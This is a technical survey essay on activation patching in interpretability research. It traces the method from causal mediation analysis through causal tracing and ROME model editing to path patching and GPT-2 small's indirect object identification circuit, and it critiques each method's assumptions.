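# How activation patching spread from causal tracing to a standard interpretability method, and what its spread assumes

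## How activation patching works

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network matter for a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves an intermediate value, then runs it on a second input, replaces the corresponding value with the saved one, and sees how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Most researchers who use the technique apply it to language models.

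Several research groups developed this procedure, or a close variant, under different names. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, list causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and representation denoising as names for one standard tool. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add resample ablation. They recommend avoiding the name "causal tracing" because it can mean either a particular 2022 experiment that adds random noise to part of the input or any patch from an intact run into a damaged one.

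By 2026, activation patching was routine. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) provides it as a tool to AI agents that design and run interpretability experiments. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies it to models that control robots. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser interface where people with no machine learning background patch a model by dragging a cell from one grid onto another.

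It is much less clear whether all these users agree about how networks compute. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found that most studies relied on ad hoc evaluations and shared no theoretical foundation. A method can spread because its users share a theory, or because it is easy to run and always returns a number. Judging between these explanations first requires knowing what the procedure involves and how strong a conclusion its results can support.

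### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split differs between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them.

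Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at a token position the residual stream and describe it as a running sum, made up of the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Schematically, at one position:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from the stream at one position to another. In a model that generates text, a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately and contains thousands of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then normalizes these logits into probabilities for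 the next token.

An activation is any of the intermediate values in this process. A component is a part of the network that a researcher chooses to treat as one unit, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. This choice determines how many components there are to search. The small open models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

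Because the model adds its components' outputs together, a researcher can replace one head's output without changing the other terms in that layer's sum. Later layers are nonlinear, though, and recompute their outputs from the new sum, so a local patch may have widespread effects.

### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda illustrate activation patching with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The first is called the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt, where "corrupted" means only that the prompt changes the behaviour under study.

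1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store ("cache") its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output. This is the corrupted run.
3. Pick a site, for example the output of the MLP layer in layer 10 at the last token of the landmark's name.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at that site with the cached one. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered value.
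5. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Repeat for every other site of interest.

The result is usually a grid of numbers with layers along one side and token positions along the other. Parts of the grid are predictable in advance. At positions before the two prompts diverge, both runs have identical activations, so a patch there has no effect. A patch that replaces the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer fully restores "Paris", since only the logits remain to be computed. The informative sites lie between these two extremes.

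Patching each site requires a full run of the model. In a model with 1,188 components, patching every component at every position separately takes 11,880 runs for one pair of ten-token prompts, so researchers later looked for approximations.

Choosing the prompts takes the most thought. They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. More importantly, the difference between them determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with variations on the Colosseum prompt. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates states that carry the identity of the landmark. Activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locate states that carry the language of the sentence. Contrasting "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" locates states that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.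 The experiment cannot detect whatever the two prompts share. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any component that simply makes the answer a country.

### Denoising, noising and other replacements

The steps above describe denoising, which puts a clean state into the corrupted run. It tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, given everything else in the corrupted run. The opposite experiment, noising, puts a corrupted state into the clean run and tests whether the clean state was necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two can give different results for the same component because denoising tests it within a corrupted run and noising tests it within a clean one.

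Published descriptions of "activation patching" disagree on the direction of patching. Zhang and Nanda and the robot study define it as denoising, which patches activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. Li and Subramani and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describe patching from the corrupted run into the clean one. When a paper uses the term without giving a direction, readers have to check which one the researchers used.

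Noising has simpler variants that don't need a carefully matched second prompt. They all overwrite an activation in the clean run, but they differ in the replacement value, and three choices are common.

- **Zero.** The researcher sets the activation to zero. This is the easiest option and the hardest to justify, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. As Mueller and colleagues point out, a neuron's ordinary resting value may be well away from zero, so later layers receive something they never met in training.
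- **The mean.** The researcher substitutes the activation's average over a set of texts, either examples of the task or general prose.
- **An activation from another input.** The researcher runs a different text and copies its value across, which is often called resampling. When that text is a matched corrupted prompt, this is exactly noising.

The choice of replacement value affects what the intervention removes. Setting a component to zero removes everything it contributed. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), using a mean or resampled value removes only the information that varies across the chosen set of texts. If every text in the set is an English sentence about a landmark, the mean still carries the information that the text is in English and about a landmark.

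Mueller and colleagues describe the choice between patching in activations from a contrasting prompt and zeroing or averaging them as a trade-off between precision and recall. In subject-verb agreement, replacing activations from "The key" with activations from "The keys" picks out components that respond to grammatical number and little else, but it misses parts of the agreement mechanism that do not depend on that contrast. Zeroing or averaging catches more of the mechanism but also picks up irrelevant components. For example, a neuron that detects the word "dog" may look important for choosing "is" over "are" when the sentence is about a dog. The choice of replacement does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani zeroed components in their main experiments and reached the same conclusions when they used means instead.

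### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one. In the landmark example, this is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". If a component raises the logit of every city equally, its effect cancels out.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. The model prefers "Paris" in the first and "Rome" in the second, and the gap between the runs is 6. A researcher patches one clean state into the corrupted run, and the logit difference rises to 2.5. The patch has moved it by 4.5 out of a possible 6, or 75%. In general:

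recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats such values as a sign that the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation.

Measuring the same patch by probability gives a different figure. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only serious candidates, logit differences of 4, −2 and 2.5 correspond to probabilities for "Paris" of about 98%, 12% and 92%, so the patch appears to recover 93% of the gap instead of 75%. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1 and change steeply in between. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the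 starting point. They prefer the logit difference, partly because components add to the residual stream and the logits are close to a linear function of that stream.

The logit difference can also give false positives. In the invented example, suppose a patch carries no information about Paris and only disrupts the computation, leaving the model indifferent between the two cities. The logit difference goes from −2 to 0, so the recovered fraction is 33%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this problem and advise checking the logits of the individual answers. If the logit for "Rome" has fallen and the logit for "Paris" has not risen, the patch has probably broken something.

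Activation patching can also be applied to models that output numbers rather than words. The robot study uses the same clean and corrupted runs, but its metric measures the error in those numbers.

### What a result supports

If the 75% is genuine and "Paris" really did rise, the researcher may conclude that the patched state carries information that matters for the contrast between these two prompts. This causal finding is stronger than observing that a state correlates with the answer, but it is limited to that contrast.

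A successful patch does not show that the model stores the fact at that site. A state in layer 20 depends on the computation in layers 1 to 19 of the clean run, and the patch imports the result of all that computation. Lincroft and colleagues decoded the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" into vocabulary tokens, and "France" came first and "Paris" third. Moving this state into the Colosseum prompt changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". This result is equally consistent with a model that looks up the location in layer 20 and one that finishes the lookup several layers earlier and carries the answer forward. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the general point that finding important activations in a module does not establish that the module's own parameters implement the capability, and it proposes intervening on weights instead.

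The finding also does not rule out other sites, since recovered fractions do not have to add up to 100%. If one state recovers 75%, the stream at the same position one layer later may well recover as much, because the information is still there. Separate routes through the network may also carry the same information.

Failed patches also need careful interpretation. If the output does not change, the relevant information may have been encoded elsewhere, but Zhao points out that the clean value may instead be incompatible with the corrupted context, or the behaviour may depend on a combination of states of which the researcher patched only one. Lincroft and colleagues tell their readers that the information was encoded elsewhere, which is a reasonable first guess for a beginner but too strong a conclusion. Whether a patch succeeds or fails, the result holds for the prompts tested and may not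 carry over to others.

### Localized and modular

Researchers often read a bright spot in a patching grid as evidence of how the network is organized, and they tend to conflate localization with modularity when they do. A behaviour is localized if its causes are concentrated in a small part of the network, while a network is modular if the roles of its parts can be described largely independently of one another.

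A system can have the first property without the second. Suppose only two clerks in an office of two hundred people can open the safe. Each morning they choose two new numbers that add up to the combination, and each clerk keeps one. Opening the safe is localized, since the other 198 people play no part in it. Both clerks are needed, but one clerk's number from Monday won't open the safe with the other's from Tuesday, because each number is useful only with the other number chosen that day.

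Real networks can also fall short of modularity when one small set of parts serves many purposes. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, where a circuit is a small set of components that seems to carry out a task. Removing a task's circuit usually hurt performance on that task more than removing a random set of the same size and composition, but removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage. The difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another.

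The reverse combination also exists, at least if "a small part of the network" means a group of neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) used a criterion from neuroscience called double dissociation: damage to one part impairs the first function and spares the second, and damage to another part does the reverse. They tested recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, trained on a set of cognitive tasks. In one type of network, removing groups of neurons produced no dissociation between two unrelated tasks, for a score of 0.00. Removing directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, raised the score to 0.47. The two tasks did depend on separable mechanisms, but these were spread across the same neurons.

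## Causal tracing and its predecessors

The idea behind activation patching comes largely from medical statistics. When a treatment changes an outcome, researchers may want to know how much of the change occurs through one intermediate step, called the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, illustrates the problem with a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which itself affects the disease, so the drug's total effect includes the aspirin's effect.

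Pearl separated the two with a pair of hypothetical comparisons. For the direct effect, give a patient the drug but hold their aspirin at whatever they would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, withhold the drug but give them the aspirin they would have taken with it:

indirect effect = outcome (no drug, aspirin as if on the drug) − outcome (no drug, usual aspirin)

James Robins and Sander Greenland had already formalized the direct effect in 1992. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted their definition and replaced their word "pure" with "natural". Robins and Greenland also saw that the effect is hard to measure in practice. Nobody can find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug without giving them the drug, so the comparison requires testing the same patient twice. Researchers don't have this problem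 with a neural network, because they can run the same network on the same input as often as they like and set any internal value by hand.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they may not in other systems. Pearl described a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, which works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect is zero, because holding aspirin at its untreated level stops the drug from working. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero. The treatment still cures the patient, and all of its benefit is an interaction effect that requires both the drug and aspirin.

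### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this framework to language models. They treated a change to the prompt as the drug and an attention head or a set of neurons as the aspirin. Their subject was gender bias in several sizes of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They measured bias by the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word:

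| Prompt | Probability of "he" | Probability of "she" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in the odds, 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers kept the "nurse" prompt, set the neuron to the value it took under "man" (noising), and measured how much the odds changed. Across sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions, the average total effect in GPT2-small was 112.3. In a copy of the model with random weights it was 0.12, so the bias came from training.

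Vig and colleagues summed up their results in three words: gender bias was sparse, synergistic and decomposable. (A shorter conference version of the paper covered only sparsity.)

They called an effect sparse when a few components carried most of it. They tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", whose continuation shows whether the model takes "she" to be the nurse or the farmer. Patching 10 of GPT2-small's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, partly because many of the remaining heads had the opposite effect. For the profession sentences, 4% of neurons were enough, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer. The pattern was less consistent in models trained to fill in masked words. In BERT-large, for example, the effects looked sparse under one way of scoring the answers but not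 under another.

"Synergistic" referred mainly to neurons. In GPT2-small, the effects of patching neurons separately added up to 4.0, while patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. In the largest model, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. For attention heads, however, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect in every model.

Some of the gap between the neurons' summed separate effects and their joint effect comes from the measure, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears that neurons act together in ways their separate scores miss. Effects on odds multiply. A hundred neurons that each raised the odds by 5% would have separate effects that sum to 5 and a joint effect of about 130, even if none of them influenced any other. The logit difference, which is the logarithm of these odds, avoids this problem. If each neuron's own effect is small,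 converting the published averages to logarithms gives summed separate effects of roughly 4.0 against a joint effect of 4.7 for GPT2-small, and 2.9 against 5.4 for the largest model. The conversion is rough, since an average of ratios does not convert exactly, but it suggests that the neurons interacted much less than the raw figures imply. The choice of measure may also explain part of the contrast with attention heads, whose effects were small enough that odds and logarithms give nearly the same result.

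"Decomposable" meant that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which the researchers found surprising in such a nonlinear model. For neurons this was true by construction, since replacing every neuron at the profession's position amounts to replacing the word. For attention heads it was an empirical finding, and it requires a head's effect to be the same whichever prompt the rest of the network is processing; that is, noising and denoising must agree. Vig and colleagues plotted one against the other across heads and examples and found a slope of 1.04, with the fitted line accounting for 78% of the variance. The heads' effects were close to additive in this task, but the method does not guarantee that they will be in another.

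### Testing a stated algorithm

Also in 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts used a very similar operation to answer a different question in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They tested whether a network implemented a particular algorithm, which they wrote down in advance.

Their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The three children are not holding plants" implies "The three children are not holding flowers", but without the "not", the second sentence implies the first. A two-step algorithm solves every such case. It works out which of the two swapped words is more general, then reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". The algorithm's one intermediate variable is the relation between the two words, and the researchers looked for a place where BERT stored this variable and used it as the algorithm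 does.

To test a candidate location, they ran BERT on two examples and moved the vector at that location from one run into the other, which they called an interchange intervention. If the relation between the words differs across the two examples, the algorithm predicts that the answer will flip. If the relation is the same, it predicts no change, even though the words differ. A location passes only if BERT's answers match both predictions.

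Geiger and colleagues chose a location in the third layer after a preliminary search over 36 locations. They ran about seven million interventions there, one for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples, then searched for subsets of examples in which every pair behaved as the algorithm predicted. The four largest they reported had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Subsets this large would almost never arise by chance, but the largest covers less than 4% of the data. They concluded that BERT "partially" embeds the algorithm. They noted that their greedy search could have missed larger subsets, and that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs.

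In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) formalized the method and illustrated it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network computes x + y, stores the result at a location L, and then adds z. To test this, the network is run on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, but with the state at L replaced by the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L stored only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it stored x + y + z, the output would be 15. All three outcomes show that L affects the output, but only 12 fits the hypothesis. Establishing that the network implements the algorithm requires the two to agree after the swap for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable.

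The paper also explains why a single effect score can't do this. Take a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, with one neuron that holds 3 + 4 and another that holds 5 + 2. Each contributes 7 to the answer of 14, so a method that scores neurons by their contribution gives them the same score, although they add different inputs. The paper makes this point about a gradient-based scoring method, but it also applies to an indirect effect, which is a single number too.

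Their main experiment used a harder version of the sentence task, which combined quantifiers, negation and adjectives. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy and a recurrent network 46.3%. Geiger and colleagues took a tree-shaped algorithm that solves the task and, for each intermediate step, looked for the largest set of examples on which each network's behaviour under intervention matched the algorithm's. For almost every step, the sets were much larger for BERT than for the recurrent network. However, the match held only on subsets of the data. They also tested each step in a separate simplified algorithm, so the results don't show that BERT carries out the whole tree at once.

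Both papers compared interventions with probing, which trains a small classifier to read information off a network's internal states. In the 2021 experiment, probes could find the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location, but interventions showed that the network used this information at only a few of them.

Vig and colleagues needed only a pair of contrasting prompts for their analysis, while Geiger and colleagues also needed an algorithm, which let them learn what a state represented as well as how much it mattered. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) later turned the interchange intervention into a training method that pushes a network towards a chosen algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) made the intervention the basis of a general theory of mechanistic interpretability, including a version for variables distributed across many parts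 of a network. Later papers disagree about which of the two lines of work deserves credit for activation patching.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores facts. Their method, which they named causal tracing, drew on Pearl and on Vig and colleagues. It uses the same three runs as other denoising experiments (clean, corrupted and patched) and differs only in how it corrupts the input, adding random noise to the subject of the sentence instead of replacing one word with another. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, enough to obscure the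 subject and probably cause a wrong answer. They then restored clean states one at a time, with the noise still in place.

The total effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is how much restoring it raises that probability above its corrupted value. Vig and colleagues had used "indirect effect" for patches in the opposite direction.

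Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, could complete correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring single states had large effects in two regions. One was in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The effect there peaked at layer 15, where restoring one state raised the probability by 8.7 points, just under half of the total effect.

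A restored state in layer 15 carries the results of all the layers before it, so the researchers tried to separate the contributions of the MLP and attention layers. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

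A further experiment restored a clean state while freezing the MLP layers after it at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention produced no such change. This is better evidence for the role of the MLP layers than the comparison of 6.6 with 1.6, because it shows that early states depend on later MLP layers for their effect.

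Individual facts differed from the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it was "Madame". The best layer also differed between facts. Choosing it separately for each fact raised the average gain at the last subject token from 8.7 to about 11 points. The general pattern recurred in other models, including one with 20 billion parameters, although attention in the early layers seemed to matter more in some of them. The method also needed strong noise, because at one standard deviation the total effect was too small to divide up.

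### The localized hypothesis and ROME

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis. When the model reaches the last token of a subject, MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it. These outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. The hypothesis places factual recall in one kind of component, one range of layers and one token, but it does not assign each fact to a particular layer. They conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

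If one middle MLP layer can store any fact, as conjectured, then changing the weights of one such layer should be enough to change a fact. To test this, Meng and colleagues developed a technique for making such changes, called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME treats W as a lookup table. The vector that enters W is a key, which identifies the subject, and the vector that comes out is a value, which holds information about it. To make the model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

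1. Find the key k for "Space Needle" by averaging the vectors that enter W at the last subject token over a number of short texts.
2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it, while a penalty discourages changes to the model's general idea of what the Space Needle is.
3. Change W so that it maps k to v and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

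The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarizes how keys vary across a large sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is a vector proportional to the gap between v and W's current output for k. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, hence the name.

The researchers used ROME to insert false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, at layer 18. Across 7,500 edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on essentially every prompt used for the edit and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the new facts, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. In one example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine,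 the model described Curie as a collaborator of physicians but still identified Robert Millikan as a physicist.

Meng and colleagues presented these results as confirmation of the hypothesis. They also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token, and generalization to paraphrases peaked at layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. They concluded that they probably understood both where the model stores facts and how.

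The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. ROME searches for a value that produces the new answer, so its near-perfect success on the edited prompt is little evidence of where the old answer came from. The results on paraphrases and similar subjects are more informative, because the search did not directly optimize for them. But they show that a middle MLP layer is a good place to write a new fact, which may not be where the model stored the old one. The tracing and editing results also matched as averages, which left open whether tracing an individual fact predicts where an edit to it will succeed. Other researchers tested this in 2023.

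### Noise, token replacement and the choice of metric

Causal tracing involved several choices that Meng and colleagues could have made differently, and Zhang and Nanda varied them systematically in 2023. They first compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with another subject of the same length in tokens, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. For the replacements, they used 145 matched pairs of factual prompts. They then patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. With noise, they saw a clear peak around layer 16, as they expected from Meng and colleagues' work. With token replacement, the peak was hardly visible. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

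Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise does more than hide the subject and also disrupts the model, because the model never encounters such embeddings in training. Their evidence came from a different task, in which GPT-2 small reads a sentence about John and Mary and has to name the person who receives something. Certain attention heads attend to the right name and copy it. On normal prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the names were swapped, the heads behaved the same way, with the roles of the two people reversed. When noise was added, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring clean states in earlier heads largely repaired this behaviour after a name swap but not after noise. They called this evidence tentative.

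Token replacement sometimes produced the sharper peaks. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was given addition and subtraction problems, the peaks from token replacement were up to four times as sharp as those from noise. In another task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. There the two methods picked out mostly different sets of attention heads, and the heads from token replacement agreed better with earlier research. A researcher therefore can't correct for the choice of corruption by discounting every noise result by a fixed factor.

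The metric also changed which tokens looked important. Zhang and Nanda added up the patching effects across all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A value below 1 means the middle tokens had the larger effect. The last subject token, which the hypothesis had singled out, was therefore no longer the most important part of the subject when the experiment used noise and the logit difference.

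Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the John and Mary task, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 after token replacement, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Probability therefore missed one head that is known to suppress the right name. The logit difference, which has no such floor, detected it.

The number of layers patched at once also affected the results. When Zhang and Nanda patched single MLP layers using noise corruption, they found only a weak peak at layer 15. Patching groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. They suggested that a block of clean layers may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them, or that the layers may jointly do something that none can do alone. In either case, the 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues reported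 for MLP layers are the effect of patching ten layers together and cannot be divided among them.

Meng and colleagues had corrupted the input with noise, measured the effect by probability and, for the MLP results, restored a window of ten layers. In Zhang and Nanda's tests on factual recall, each of these choices made the effect look more concentrated than the alternative did. The evidence for localized facts is therefore weaker than it appeared from the original traces, though this does not refute the hypothesis. The window cannot explain the 8.7-point peak at layer 15, because that peak came from restoring a single state.

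Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens wherever possible and using noise only when there was no suitable replacement. They preferred the logit difference to probability, and considered a measure of change in the model's whole output distribution reasonable when searching for circuits. They advised patching single layers first, and groups only if the individual effects are small. They also suggested corrupting different tokens in turn. In the John and Mary task, altering the second "John" missed most of the three heads that copy the name into the answer, while altering the first mentions of both names usually revealed all three.

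## Path patching and the indirect object circuit

Zhang and Nanda could judge their results on the John and Mary task because Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already identified the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they traced the task backwards through the model, from the final prediction to the names in the prompt.

Ordinary activation patching cannot show which connection carried an effect. Suppose that patching a head in layer 7 lowers the score of the right answer. The head may have written that answer into the residual stream itself, or it may have passed information to a head in layer 9 that wrote it. Everything downstream recomputes after a patch, so the experiment measures only the combined effect of all the head's routes. To isolate one connection, a researcher has to patch it and leave the head's other routes unchanged.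 Wang and colleagues called their method for doing this path patching.

Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave a higher logit to the indirect object than to the subject 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference was 3.56. The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice and there was no single right answer.

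### The algorithm

Path patching measures the effect of one component, the sender, on another, the receiver. The receiver is often an attention head, which has three kinds of input. A head computes a query at its own position, and a key and a value at every position it can see. The match between the query and each key sets how much attention that position gets, and the head outputs a mix of the values weighted by attention. A sender can therefore influence a head through its query, its keys or its values, and path patching can target each of these separately. It takes four runs of the model:

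1. **Pass A.** Run the corrupted prompt and cache the activations.
2. **Pass B.** Run the clean prompt and cache the activations.
3. **Pass C.** Run the clean prompt again, with the sender set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its clean output. Save the input that reaches the receiver.
4. **Pass D.** Run the clean prompt once more with nothing frozen, but give the receiver the saved input. Everything after the receiver recomputes. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

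The freezing in pass C isolates the connection between sender and receiver. A sender in layer 7 could also affect a receiver in layer 9 through a head in layer 8, so pass C holds the layer-8 heads at their clean outputs to block that route. Pass D lifts the freeze so that the change in the receiver can affect the answer normally.

Wang and colleagues did not freeze the MLP layers, so a "direct" path in their sense may run through several of them, and the sender's measured effect includes whatever those layers do with its output. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, they used the final state of the residual stream as the receiver. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The method is a form of noising, so patching a path that helps the model should lower the logit difference.

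### From the answer back to the names

The researchers first patched the path from each of the model's 144 heads to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero), 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so in the intact model these two heads reduce the logit difference in favor of the right answer.

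At the end of the prompt, the first three heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the weight matrices that determine a head's output, and converted the result into scores for the vocabulary. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these the name mover heads. The two opposing heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers speculated that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

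Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". With the name movers' queries as the receiver, they found that four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, had a large effect. Patching all four paths at once shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues called the four "S-inhibition heads" because these heads suppress attention to the subject.

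S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers went back to ordinary activation patching and replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Both kinds of information contributed, but position mattered more. Reversing only the name information reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing only the position information reduced it to −0.99. Reversing both gave −3.16, so the logit for "John" then exceeded the logit for "Mary" by nearly the original margin in the other direction.

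The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", but they carry information about where the first one is, which some earlier head must have supplied. Path patching into their values identified two groups of heads. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first. Induction heads can find "went" because previous token heads add information at that position that "John" came just before.

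The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
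| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Each head matters at particular positions, and the circuit covers 1.1% of all (head, token position) pairs. But the circuit is specific to one trained model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 small needs three heads to carry the answer, while five models with the same architecture and almost the same accuracy need only two.

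Wang and colleagues also predicted that if the model finds the recipient by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompts, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a similar sentence about John instead, it was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, though the researchers admitted that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

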